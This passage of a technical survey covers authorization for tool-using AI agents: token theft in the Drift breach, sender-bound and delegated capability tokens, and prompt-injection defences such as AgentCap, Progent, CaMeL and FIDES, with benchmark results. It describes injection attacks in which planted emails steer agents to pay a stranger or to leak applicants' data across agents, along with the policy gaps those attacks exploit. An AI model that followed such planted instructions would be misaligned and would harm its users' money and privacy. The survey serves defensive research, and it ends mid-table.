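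*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers used the tokens to export data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August. They ran ordinary database queries, first to count the customers' accounts, users and support cases, and then to retrieve the records. They searched the stolen data for more credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes one of the Google analysts as saying that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

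Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's platform, and the attackers did not need one, because their requests came with valid tokens from an application that the customers had approved. The attackers took the chatbot's credentials and used them directly, without needing to mislead the chatbot, so a defence against prompt injection would have made no difference.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, 12 days after the first known use of stolen tokens. In an alert that day, Salesloft told customers to reconnect the two applications but didn't mention the theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers reading it would have had little reason to search for missing data.

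The revocation covered both access tokens, which a client presents to a service, and refresh tokens, which it exchanges for new access tokens. A short expiry on access tokens gives little protection against a thief who also has a refresh token. Narrow scope protects better than short expiry. The attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attackers could not have reached any other account at the same companies, because those tokens covered only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

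### Binding a token to its sender

A sender-constrained token works only together with a secret that the thief would have to steal separately. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one method. The client, here the agent's runtime, creates a key pair and uses it when it requests a token. The authorization server ties the token to the public key. From then on, the runtime signs a new proof for every request with the private key, and each proof contains:

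- the request's method and web address, for example a POST to the bank's payment address
- the time and a unique identifier
- a hash of the token
- a random value from the server, if the server has demanded one

The bank checks the signature, confirms that the key is the one tied to the token, and compares the other fields with the request. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce a proof. An old proof doesn't help much, because it is valid only briefly and for one address, and the bank can reject an identifier it has seen before.

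This also protects against dishonest services. A client has to reveal its token to every service it calls, and a dishonest service could replay a bearer token at the bank. Naming the intended service in the token would also prevent this, but Fett and colleagues say many deployments have found it too cumbersome.

The DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain a payment's recipient and amount. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect those, so the token still has to limit them.

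*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* specifies another method. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and the authorization server ties the token to that certificate. The bank then accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. This suits an agent running on a company's own server, but DPoP is easier for applications that run in a browser, where client certificates are awkward for users.

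Either method might have stopped the Drift thefts, depending on where Drift kept its keys. If Drift had stored them beside the tokens, the attackers could have taken both. If it had kept them in hardware that signs requests but never releases the keys, the attackers would have had to work from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft could have cut them off.

AgentCap's gateway checks which agent is presenting a token, so its tokens aren't pure bearer tokens. The protection this gives depends on how the agent proves its identity. If the gateway accepted whatever name came with the call, someone who stole a token could use it by giving the right agent's name.

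### Keeping tokens out of the model's context

A model can use a token without reading it. For example, the model can propose a payment, and the runtime can then fetch the token from separate storage and attach it to the call.

If the token were in the model's context, an attacker could plant text telling the model to copy the token into an email or a web address, and a bearer token would work for whoever received it. The token might also end up in conversation logs, in summaries the agent saves, or with the company that hosts the model. A token that expires after thirty seconds limits the damage from an old log, but an attacker who receives it immediately may need only a few seconds.

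Removing the token from the context isn't enough if the agent can read it some other way. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the token it used in a file. A runtime has much the same weakness if it stores tokens or a DPoP key where the agent's shell can read them.

Hiding the token also doesn't prevent the model from misusing it through the runtime. Fett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for browser applications, where an attacker who runs hostile code inside the application may be unable to extract the key but can still make requests with it. They consider this outside what DPoP can address. In the same way, an attacker who uses prompt injection never obtains the token, but the runtime attaches a valid one to every call the misled agent proposes.

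### Tokens or a lookup on every call

Instead of checking a token, the bank can ask a central service whether to allow each call. The service always has the current rules, so a revocation takes effect on the next call, and it can easily count uses. But if the service fails, the bank has to either refuse all payments or accept them unchecked.

Tokens that the bank checks offline avoid that dependence, but revocation is slower because a revoked token keeps working until it expires. If tokens last an hour, an agent can keep working through an outage of up to an hour, but a thief may be able to use a stolen token for just as long. Cutting the lifetime to thirty seconds leaves a thief very little time, but it also means the agent stops within half a minute of the issuer failing. An agent that works continuously for eight hours needs 8 one-hour tokens or 960 thirty-second ones, so very short lifetimes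 bring back most of the traffic of a central lookup.

Birgisson and colleagues describe several compromises. The bank can keep each macaroon's key in a database and revoke the macaroon by deleting the entry, but then every server that verifies macaroons needs access to the database. It can instead put a version number in each macaroon and reject those below the current number. Servers then need only the current number, but raising it revokes many macaroons at once. The bank can also make a macaroon require a recent confirmation from a revocation service. The agent's software fetches the confirmation, which may be valid for only a few seconds, and can use it for many macaroons at once.

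Tokens do little for AgentCap's availability, because the agent still needs the engine for each new permission and the gateway still needs current records of uses and revocations. Suresh and Gao didn't compare the system with a plain lookup, which could probably enforce the same rules when one company runs the agent, engine and gateway. The signature is more useful when different organisations run these parts. For example, a bank with the engine's public key can confirm the engine's decision without access to the company's policy or trust scores.

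A sensible choice between offline and online checks would depend on how much harm a wrong call could do. The invoice agent could read mail with a token that lasts several minutes and that the mail server checks offline. For the payment, the bank would check the token against its record of used and revoked tokens, and refuse to pay if it couldn't reach that record. An outage might then delay the payment, but it couldn't cause the bank to pay the bill twice.

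### Permission and purpose

Even the strictest check of a token establishes only that the agent has permission to make the call, not that it has a good reason to. If the user means to dispute the electricity bill, a planted email could persuade the agent to pay it immediately, and every field would still match. The problem is worse with a token for reading mail, because the permission covers private messages unrelated to the bill. Even AgentCap's field for the declared purpose contains only what the model supplied. Narrow fields help by reducing the number of harmful actions a valid token permits.

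In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) objects that capability systems reduce the decision to yes or no, and proposes pricing the risk of each action as an insurer would. The agent has a budget, and a risky action goes ahead only if the budget covers its price. Otherwise the system substitutes something safer, such as a draft for a person to approve. In Chen's tests of three models on a live database, a low budget prevented losses with all three.

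Pricing limits the total harm an agent can do, but it doesn't reveal the agent's purpose either. Under Chen's rules, an action that commits an outside party goes to a person, and a bank transfer might count as such an action. If it doesn't, and it falls below a fixed cap, its price is zero and it goes ahead, whether the money is going to the electricity company's account or the stranger's.

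## How is authority narrowed when one agent delegates to another?

An agent can delegate part of its task to a sub-agent, which then needs some authority too. Suppose the invoice agent uses a reading agent to find the electricity bill and a payment agent to pay it. The reading agent needs access only to the mailbox, where it opens strangers' emails, and the payment agent needs access only to the bank. The split improves security only if each sub-agent gets less authority than the invoice agent has.

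### Copying a credential or narrowing it

The simplest way to give a sub-agent authority is to give it a copy of the invoice agent's own credential. Dantuluri and Sundi built a test runtime that does this, modelled on common practice in agent frameworks. An attacker who controlled a sub-agent in that runtime could use the delegating agent's full authority.

Suppose the invoice agent's credential lets it read all the user's mail and pay anyone from her current account. The table shows the worst each sub-agent could do if it followed instructions planted in text it reads.

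| | With a copied credential | With a narrowed token |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading agent** | Read all her mail and empty the account | Read her mail for ten minutes |
| **Payment agent** | Read all her mail and empty the account | Pay the electricity company up to 120 euros, once |

Even with a narrowed token, the reading agent may report the stranger's account number as the electricity company's. If the invoice agent takes the payee from that report, the payment token will name the stranger and the bank will accept it. The user or the policy engine should therefore fix the payee in the invoice agent's own token before any agent opens the mail, because a token narrowed from that one can't authorize a payment to anyone else.

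Delegation can also lose information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes chains in which each agent passes on only part of the task, and the last agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the runtime but not the user. If the tool makes a bank payment, the bank cannot tell which user requested it.

### AgentCap's rule for a child token

In AgentCap, an agent that holds a token can sign a child token for another agent in the same session. Suresh and Gao require the child (marked with a prime) to satisfy five conditions:

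```
action'    =  action
resource'  =  resource
uses'      ≤  uses
expiry'    ≤  expiry
depth'     <  depth
```

The delegation depth is the number of further times agents may pass the authority on. The policy must also allow delegation between the two agents' types. In the sample banking policy, a supervisor may delegate to a worker, with a maximum depth of three.

Suppose the invoice agent's payment token allows one use, expires at 14:00:30 and has a delegation depth of two. The agent can give the payment agent one use until 14:00:25 with a depth of zero, but it can't extend the expiry to 14:05. The payment agent's model may need several seconds to propose the call, so tokens meant for delegation may have to last longer than thirty seconds.

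The rule protects the whole chain even though it compares each child only with its parent. If a third token expires no later than the second, and the second no later than the first, then the third expires no later than the first. The same reasoning applies to the other limits. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction that when packaged skills call other skills, and each set of permissions lies within the one before, the last set lies within the first.

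The depth has to shrink at every step, while the other limits may stay the same. Otherwise, two agents could pass identical tokens back and forth forever, and every step would be valid. Long chains also weaken security because, as Niyikiza (2026) points out in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, each hop adds an agent whose choices the enforcement point has to trust. For example, if a token allows payments to the electricity company or the landlord, a misled agent in the middle of the chain could pass on only the right to pay the landlord, which is a valid narrowing.

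AgentCap's rule has two gaps that a designer would need to close elsewhere. The first is that delegation can't narrow the resource, so a token that covers every transfer from the account still covers every transfer after it is delegated. *DelegateGuard* (2026) lets a parent agent narrow the purpose, data, operations and destinations as well. In its example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract delegates the formatting to a second agent, which may only transform the text and send it to the user. If the request also lists an outside web address as a destination, DelegateGuard refuses it before the second agent starts.

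Each kind of limit needs its own definition of "narrower". A limit of 120 euros is narrower than one of 500. But a limit to mail from the electricity company and a limit to mail with "invoice" in the subject line overlap without either containing the other, so neither is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that what counts as narrower has to be defined for the particular domain.

The other gap is that the inequality checks each child separately, so a parent with one use could sign two children with one use each. To prevent two payments, the enforcement point has to count both children's calls against the same total. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) relies on a related condition to prove that the possible damage never grows along a chain, which is that each child must inherit the record of what its parent has already used up.

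### From the last token back to the root

When the payment agent presents its child token, AgentCap's gateway works backwards:

1. It checks the invoice agent's signature, which covers every other field of the child token.
2. It compares the child's limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits, taken when the invoice agent delegated.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the child token.
4. It moves to the parent. If the parent is itself a child, the gateway repeats these steps.
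5. At the root, it checks for revocation and verifies the policy engine's signature.

The gateway also makes its usual checks on the call, including which agent is presenting the token. It rechecks the chain on every call, so if the engine revokes the invoice agent's token, the payment agent's next call fails, even though nobody revoked the payment agent's own token.

Checking only the last token would not be enough, because the invoice agent's signature would be equally valid on a child token that allowed a hundred uses, or on one derived from a token the engine never issued.

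Verifying a three-level chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Suresh and Gao designed these attempts themselves, so the results don't show how AgentCap would fare against an attacker who looks for other methods.

Suresh and Gao also discuss Agentic JWT, which ties authority to the user's intent and to steps in a workflow, and SAGA, which governs communication between agents. AgentCap lets agents exchange messages freely, but receiving a message gives an agent no authority. Restricting messages could keep the reading agent from contacting the payment agent directly, but a false account number could still reach the payment agent through the invoice agent.

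### Narrowing a token without the issuer

Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work. Niyikiza's proposal is designed for that case. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the second, from 15 June, expires on 17 December unless someone renews or replaces it. This is an individual draft, so the IETF has not endorsed it.

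A holder derives a narrower token on its own, without contacting the issuer. For the invoice, the two tokens might contain the following:

```
root token       holder:        invoice agent
                 read_mail:     any arguments
                 send_payment:  payee = ELECTRICITY, amount ≤ 120
                 expires 14:30, two further delegations allowed
                 signed by the issuer

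derived token    holder:        payment agent
                 send_payment:  payee = ELECTRICITY, amount ≤ 120
                 expires 14:10, no further delegation allowed
                 includes a hash of the root token
                 signed by the invoice agent
```

The bank needs only the issuer's public key to verify all this. It uses that key to check the root token, which contains the invoice agent's public key. It then uses the invoice agent's key to check the derived token, which contains the payment agent's key. The payment agent also has to sign a proof for the particular call. Unlike a DPoP proof, it covers the call's arguments, so nobody can change the recipient or the amount afterwards. The hash stops anyone from attaching the derived token to a different parent, such as a similar token that the invoice agent holds for another task.

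*InterSAGE* (2026) distinguishes designs that build narrowing into the credential from those that only check it at runtime. Niyikiza's tokens still need a runtime check. The invoice agent's software could sign a derived token for 5,000 euros with a valid signature, and the bank would reject it only because it compares the limit with the parent token's. The holder of a macaroon, by contrast, can't create a wider token.

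The comparison is the newest part of the design, and Niyikiza reports that formal verification of its rules is still in progress. The rules are cautious where it is hard to establish that a child token's limits fall within its parent's. In the March version, Niyikiza requires a child's regular expression (a pattern that text must match) to be identical to its parent's. The bank would therefore reject some narrower tokens, but it wouldn't accept a wider one by mistake.

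Neil Madden objected to this design on the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth working group. Adding a restriction to a macaroon removes the value needed to undo it, whereas here the parent token stays valid, and the sub-agent needs a copy of it to present the chain. He asked what stops a sub-agent from using the parent token instead. Niyikiza answered that the sub-agent would also need the parent's private key, and that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, so that one agent can delegate to several others and keep working itself. But he agreed that the design lacks this property of macaroons. A thief who steals the invoice agent's key gets all of that agent's authority until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

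The March version also had a separate delegation token, which let its holder delegate to other agents but not call tools. An invoice agent with only that token couldn't have made the payment with the same key. The June version drops this distinction and merely recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that act.

### Asking the issuer for a narrower token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies the main alternative. The IETF published it as RFC 8693 in January 2020. As a Proposed Standard, it has a much firmer status than either draft. The invoice agent sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a narrower one for the payment agent. If the server approves the request, it issues the new token itself.

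The new token can record who is acting for whom. The user appears as the subject and the payment agent as the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside:

```
"sub": "user",
"act": { "sub": "payment agent",
         "act": { "sub": "invoice agent" } }
```

This record does not narrow authority. According to Niyikiza, it lists the earlier actors for information, and they do not form a chain that the bank could verify for itself. The bank has to trust the server to have reduced the permissions each time.

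| | The holder derives a token | The issuer exchanges a token |
|---|---|---|
| **Revocation** | The draft defines none for individual tokens, and relies on short lifetimes | The issuer knows which tokens it issued, but still has to inform the bank of a revocation |
| **Availability** | Agents can delegate while the issuer is offline | Every delegation needs the issuer |
| **Privacy** | The bank receives the whole chain, and the issuer need not learn of the delegation | The issuer learns of every delegation, and the bank receives one token |
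| **Who acted for whom** | A signature from each holder's key | The issuer's statement, with names for the user and the agents |

Niyikiza says weaker revocation is inherent to verifying tokens offline. A companion document may eventually define a way to revoke a token and everything derived from it. Payments aren't entirely offline, because the draft requires the enforcement point to keep a record of the proofs it has already accepted.

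The root token would also reveal private information to the bank in this example, because it shows that the user's agent reads her mail. With an exchange, the server could leave that out.

A chain of signatures proves which key approved each step, but the bank may not know who controls that key. An exchanged token can name everyone involved, but it is only as reliable as its issuer. Services also represent these names in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) proposes a field that would record each delegation in a verifiable form.

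Token exchange is the better choice for paying one electricity bill a month, because contacting the issuer that rarely is no burden and revocation is easier. Offline derivation makes more sense when agents delegate to one another many times a minute or work for different organisations.

### Binding the last token to one transaction

*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) combines parts of both approaches. Agents obtain tokens through an exchange, but the enforcement point verifies the whole chain offline. A root token sets the maximum authority, and delegated tokens can narrow it, up to a permitted depth. A final token permits one declared action and lasts for seconds.

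For the payment, the final token would contain a hash of the tool, its arguments and the bank service that should receive the call, so the bank would refuse the call if the account number had been changed. The issuer and the bank must convert the call to text in exactly the same way before hashing it. Coetzee ranks a mismatch between the two conversions as the most likely serious fault, and says it could let a call bypass authorisation completely.

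The two drafts treat a missing limit differently. If a child of the 120-euro token contains no amount limit, Niyikiza's verifier rejects the chain, while Coetzee's accepts it and applies the parent's limit. Both rules prevent an agent from escaping a limit by leaving it out of the child token.

In Coetzee's design, the bank also keeps a signed list of revoked tokens and refuses the payment if it has no current copy. It doesn't fetch the list while deciding on a payment, so a revocation doesn't take effect until the bank next updates its copy. To protect the privacy of the human who authorised the task, every token in the chain includes the same coded reference to her instead of her name.

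The abstract claims that a token is useless to a compromised agent for anything but the declared action. This holds if the agent is compromised after it declares the action. But if planted text misleads the agent before then, the agent may declare the payment the attacker wants, and the token will match that payment. Coetzee accepts that the hash can't show whether the declared action was wise, and leaves that judgment to the policy.

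The current fourth version dates from July 2026 and expires on 20 January 2027. It is also an individual submission, and Coetzee intends it as an experimental specification rather than a standard. It corrects two substantive errors in the previous version, one of which confused the OAuth security guidelines with *Transaction Tokens*, a separate draft from the OAuth working group. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft from September, is meant to converge with Niyikiza's and Coetzee's drafts, so all these formats may still change.

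### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi tested the issuer-based approach by building a broker, a program of about 160 lines of Python that sits between the agents and their tools, exchanges tokens, and checks every call. For each delegation, the broker issues a short-lived token with narrower authority and ties it to the receiving agent's workload identity, a cryptographic identity for the running program. Revoking a token also revokes those derived from it.

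In a simulation of 2,000 random delegations, an attacker was assumed to control the sub-agent each time. The artificial environment had 8,100 possible actions, and a sub-agent with a copied credential could reach all of them. With the broker's tokens, it could reach only the actions in its assigned subtask, an average of 1.5.

The size of this difference depends on how the simulation was set up. Doubling the number of possible actions would double the first figure and leave the second unchanged, while larger subtasks would raise the second. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the finding that what a sub-agent can do depends on its task rather than on the size of the system. The experiment supports that finding, but it doesn't show how narrowly developers would define real subtasks.

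The broker also accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Random guesses had almost no chance against the signature scheme, so this mostly tested the code that reads and checks tokens. Eleven deliberate attacks also failed, including attempts to remove a restriction and to delegate a token the attacker didn't hold.

In one further test, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token. The protection against theft therefore depends on how reliably the surrounding infrastructure identifies each program.

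The experiment used no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to the agent frameworks they examined. They also have a commercial interest, since VotalAI's product is based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test. The experiment tested only the small broker, so its results are not evidence of the product's performance.

### Misusing a part and combining parts

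Narrowing limits the authority each agent receives, but an agent can still misuse that authority. The reading agent, for example, can search for the user's medical letters instead of the bill. Niyikiza lists this among the threats that the tokens do not address. The tokens restrict the available calls and arguments, but not which of the permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often.

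Several agents can also do together what none could do alone. Suppose the invoice agent uses a third sub-agent to email the landlord and gives it a token that allows mail to any address. The reading agent can't send anything, and the email agent can't open the mailbox. But the reading agent can include a bank statement in its report, and the email agent can then send that report to a stranger, with every token in both chains still valid.

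*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a small example to prove that checking each agent separately can't guarantee that the whole system is safe. In the example, reaching a forbidden goal requires two capabilities at once, and each of two agents has a different one, so they can reach the goal together but not alone.

Muruaga checks each call against everything that has already happened in the session. The policy lists forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and sending messages outside. Delegation can remove permitted actions and add forbidden combinations, but not the reverse. If a reading agent opens a confidential message, an email agent in the same session can no longer send anything outside.

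AgentCap can also forbid combinations of permissions across a session, but its rule applies to permissions that agents hold at the same time. If AgentCap counts only tokens that are still valid, the reading token could expire before the email agent requests its own, and the bank statement would still be in the report. Muruaga's record of past actions would cover that case.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's call directly after the first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the attack could get a model to make that call. In the four AgentDojo domains, the share of attempted data thefts that succeeded fell from 75–100% to zero. But people sometimes want the forbidden combination, for example when they ask an agent to forward an invoice to their accountant. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9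 in another.

Muruaga's guarantee applies only to combinations that somebody has listed. It also requires the system to decide on calls one at a time, because two simultaneous calls could each pass a check against a history that doesn't yet include the other. Even then, an attacker could divide the work between two sessions.

An agent's authority may also need to narrow after delegation. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it should still be able to use after another agent's security status changes. Suppose the invoice agent delegates to both sub-agents, and a monitor later discovers that the reading agent followed planted text. Revoking the reading agent's token does not affect the payment agent's, because neither token was derived from the other. But the payment agent may already have the false account number, so the runtime would have to trace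 where the information went as well as where the authority came from.

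## How many attacks do these checks stop, and what gets through?

In tests by Suresh and Gao, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with one model and from 33.23% to zero with another, and the agents still finished most of their users' tasks. How well these results apply to the invoice agent depends on what the tests count as an attack and who wrote the policies.

### What the benchmarks count

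The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an office workspace, a bank, a Slack account and a travel service. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) counts 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in it. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 attacked cases. In each case, the benchmark plants the attacker's instruction in material the agent can read, such as an email, file or web page.

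InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which an attacker tries either to cause direct harm or to steal data. These cases share only 17 user tasks, so each task appears 62 times on average. Suresh and Gao added 51 cases without an attack to measure ordinary performance as well.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers also measure how many user tasks the agent completes, both with and without attacks. A task completed under attack counts even if the agent also did what the attacker wanted. Without AgentCap, GPT-4o completed 73.61% of the user tasks under attack on AgentDojo, while 45.63% of the attacks succeeded. These add up to 119%, so in at least 19% of cases the agent must have done both, and a user who checked only their own task would not have noticed the attack.

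The scoring has known faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but planted text has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could complete the task. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) found that AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful even though a policy check had blocked the call.

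### AgentCap's results

Suresh and Gao ran each model with and without AgentCap on the same cases.

| | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
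| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

Without attacks, GPT-4o completed three fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks when AgentCap was in use, and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. When AgentCap refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and can try another way or return to the user's task. This helps explain why task completion under attack hardly changed on AgentDojo.

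The policies could have had gaps despite the two zeros. On AgentDojo, both models presumably faced the same frozen rules, with the same gaps, yet about 48 attacks succeeded with GPT-4o and none with GPT-5.4. The zero is therefore partly due to the newer model, and a different attack might have succeeded against it through one of those gaps.

### Progent's two sets of results

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, the model that wrote each policy also revised it as the agent worked, and the software approved every request to widen it. Shi and colleagues call this the worst case because it represents a user who agrees to everything. The revised policies still stopped more attacks than the fixed first policy, which let 2.5% through, probably because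 most revisions narrowed the policy and only 6% widened it. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it, no attack succeeded.

On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also helped models that already resisted injections well. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

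Progent's results were worse when Suresh and Gao ran it themselves. With GPT-4o, it completed 68.04% of AgentDojo tasks without attacks and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. Without attacks, Progent completed 66 tasks, AgentCap 76, and the unprotected agent 79. Suresh and Gao also report a lower attack success rate for AgentCap than for Progent.

Suresh and Gao attribute the difference in completed tasks to Progent's overly narrow policies. This is plausible, but people wrote AgentCap's policies for a whole domain, while a model wrote Progent's from a single request. The comparison is therefore partly between human and machine policy writers. The approval setting could matter too, because an agent that can't widen its policy will leave more tasks unfinished. Suresh and Gao don't say which setting they used.

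The attack figures aren't directly comparable either. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily. Suresh and Gao restored both attacks, which make up 40 of their 949 cases. If all 40 succeeded, they would add about four percentage points to Progent's attack success rate. But these cases can't fully explain why attacks on the undefended agent also succeeded more often in the rerun. Adding 40 successes to the original results would raise that rate from 39.9% to about 42%, and Suresh and Gao measured 45.63%.

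### The right tool with the wrong recipient

Permission to use the payment tool doesn't limit who may receive the money, and in the invoice example only the account number is wrong. Expiry times and call limits don't detect a wrong account number. In a separate scenario with three malicious calls, Suresh and Gao tested a comparison system that had only those two controls, and it allowed eight calls before its budget ran out. AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls.

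AgentCap's argument-provenance check compares values. The policy author labels individual fields as trusted or untrusted and lists the arguments that need protection. While the agent works, AgentCap records which values appeared in each source. Before allowing a payment, it looks up the recipient in this record.

Suppose the policy author has marked the bank's list of saved payees as trusted. The check would then treat four possible account numbers as follows:

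| Recipient's account | Where the number has appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The electricity company's saved account | The saved payees and the invoice | Passes |
| The stranger's account | The stranger's email | Refused |
| The landlord's account | The saved payees | Passes |
| The electricity company's new account | A genuine email from the company | Refused |

The landlord's account passes because the check confirms only that a trusted source contains the account number, not that the landlord is the right payee for this bill. A task-specific rule naming the electricity company as the payee would block this payment. The last row is a false denial.

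Comparing values works better for account numbers than for amounts. A long account number is unlikely to appear in a trusted source by chance, but an amount like "120" might appear there as a house number or last month's bill.

### What got past AgentCap

Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o into three groups, without giving the size of each.

Some attacks were meant only to change what the agent tells the user. For example, a planted email might make the agent say that the electricity bill has already been paid. The agent makes no harmful tool call, so AgentCap has nothing to block, but the user may miss the payment deadline. Progent can't block these attacks either, and Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude them from what it defends against. The hotel attacks that Suresh and Gao restored may belong partly to this group, since an agent can recommend a hotel without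 booking anything. There are enough of them to make up a large part of the roughly 48 successful attacks on AgentDojo.

Other attacks used arguments that the policy didn't protect. If a policy protects a payment's recipient but not its reference line, an attacker can change the reference, perhaps so that the electricity company credits someone else's account.

In the remaining cases, the policy did protect the argument, but the attacker's value came from a field that nobody had labelled. For example, a policy author might mark the body of an email as untrusted but forget the subject line, and the check would then miss an attacker's account number placed there. Treating every unlabelled field as untrusted would close this gap, but would also cause more false denials when someone forgot to mark a reliable field as trusted.

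Suresh and Gao describe the second and third groups as policy gaps, not enforcement failures. Developers can use this distinction to decide whether to repair the policy or its enforcement, but the user loses the same money either way.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the mail is opened

Information-flow control goes further than comparing values. It attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along when software copies, combines or summarises the data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines such labels with two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no emails or other tool results, and writes a short program for the whole task. The reading model processes untrusted text but has no tools. For the invoice, the program might look like this in simplified form:

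```
mail    = read_mail()
account = reading_model("Which account should receive the
                         electricity payment?", mail)
send_payment(payee = account, amount = 120)
```

The stranger's email can't add a line to this program, because the planning model finished writing it before the email was opened. An instruction to forward the inbox, for instance, would have no effect. But the email can still cause the reading model to return the wrong account number. The program would then run exactly as written and pay the stranger.

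CaMeL handles this second problem with its labels, which it calls "capabilities". Unlike the capability tokens described earlier, these labels travel with data and help determine where it may go. A policy can use them to stop the program from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. For the invoice, a policy would have to refuse any recipient that came from an untrusted email.

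Peters-Gill and colleagues published new tests of CaMeL in October 2026. One of them, Shumailov, helped design CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinator and ran all 949 attacked cases with five models. They set no data policies, so the tests measured only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance.

| Attack success rate | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate data channel |
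|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks in the middle column all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, the coordinator asked a database agent for details of job applicants, summarised them and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. Neither the coordinator's nor the database agent's planning model received it, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

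The improved version sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner gets only the instruction and the names of the attached values, and CaMeL's interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output. This stopped the remaining successful attacks.

The restriction lowers task completion even without an attack. On another benchmark with 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The separate data channel lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. A planner that can't read a tool's output needs the output's format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to add descriptions of the output to every tool.

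### FIDES: hiding only the untrusted parts

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner work step by step and read trusted results as they arrive. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If the software combines trusted and untrusted text, the result is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

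Once a simple agent with these labels has read one untrusted email, all its later decisions are untrusted, and the policy blocks any payment. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a variable name before it reaches the planner. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or use a separate model without tools to extract something from it. It can also load the original text, but this makes the rest of its work untrusted.

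The planner can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list. For the invoice, it could ask which saved payee sent the bill and allow only three answers: "the electricity company", "the landlord" or "neither". A planted email could then at worst change the answer to "the landlord", but it couldn't introduce the stranger's account. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because they found that few tasks needed it.

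In those tests with GPT-4o, they judged that 152 attacks really succeeded against an agent without checks. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks turned off and none with them on. Its effect on completed tasks, in the absence of attacks, varied widely between settings:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
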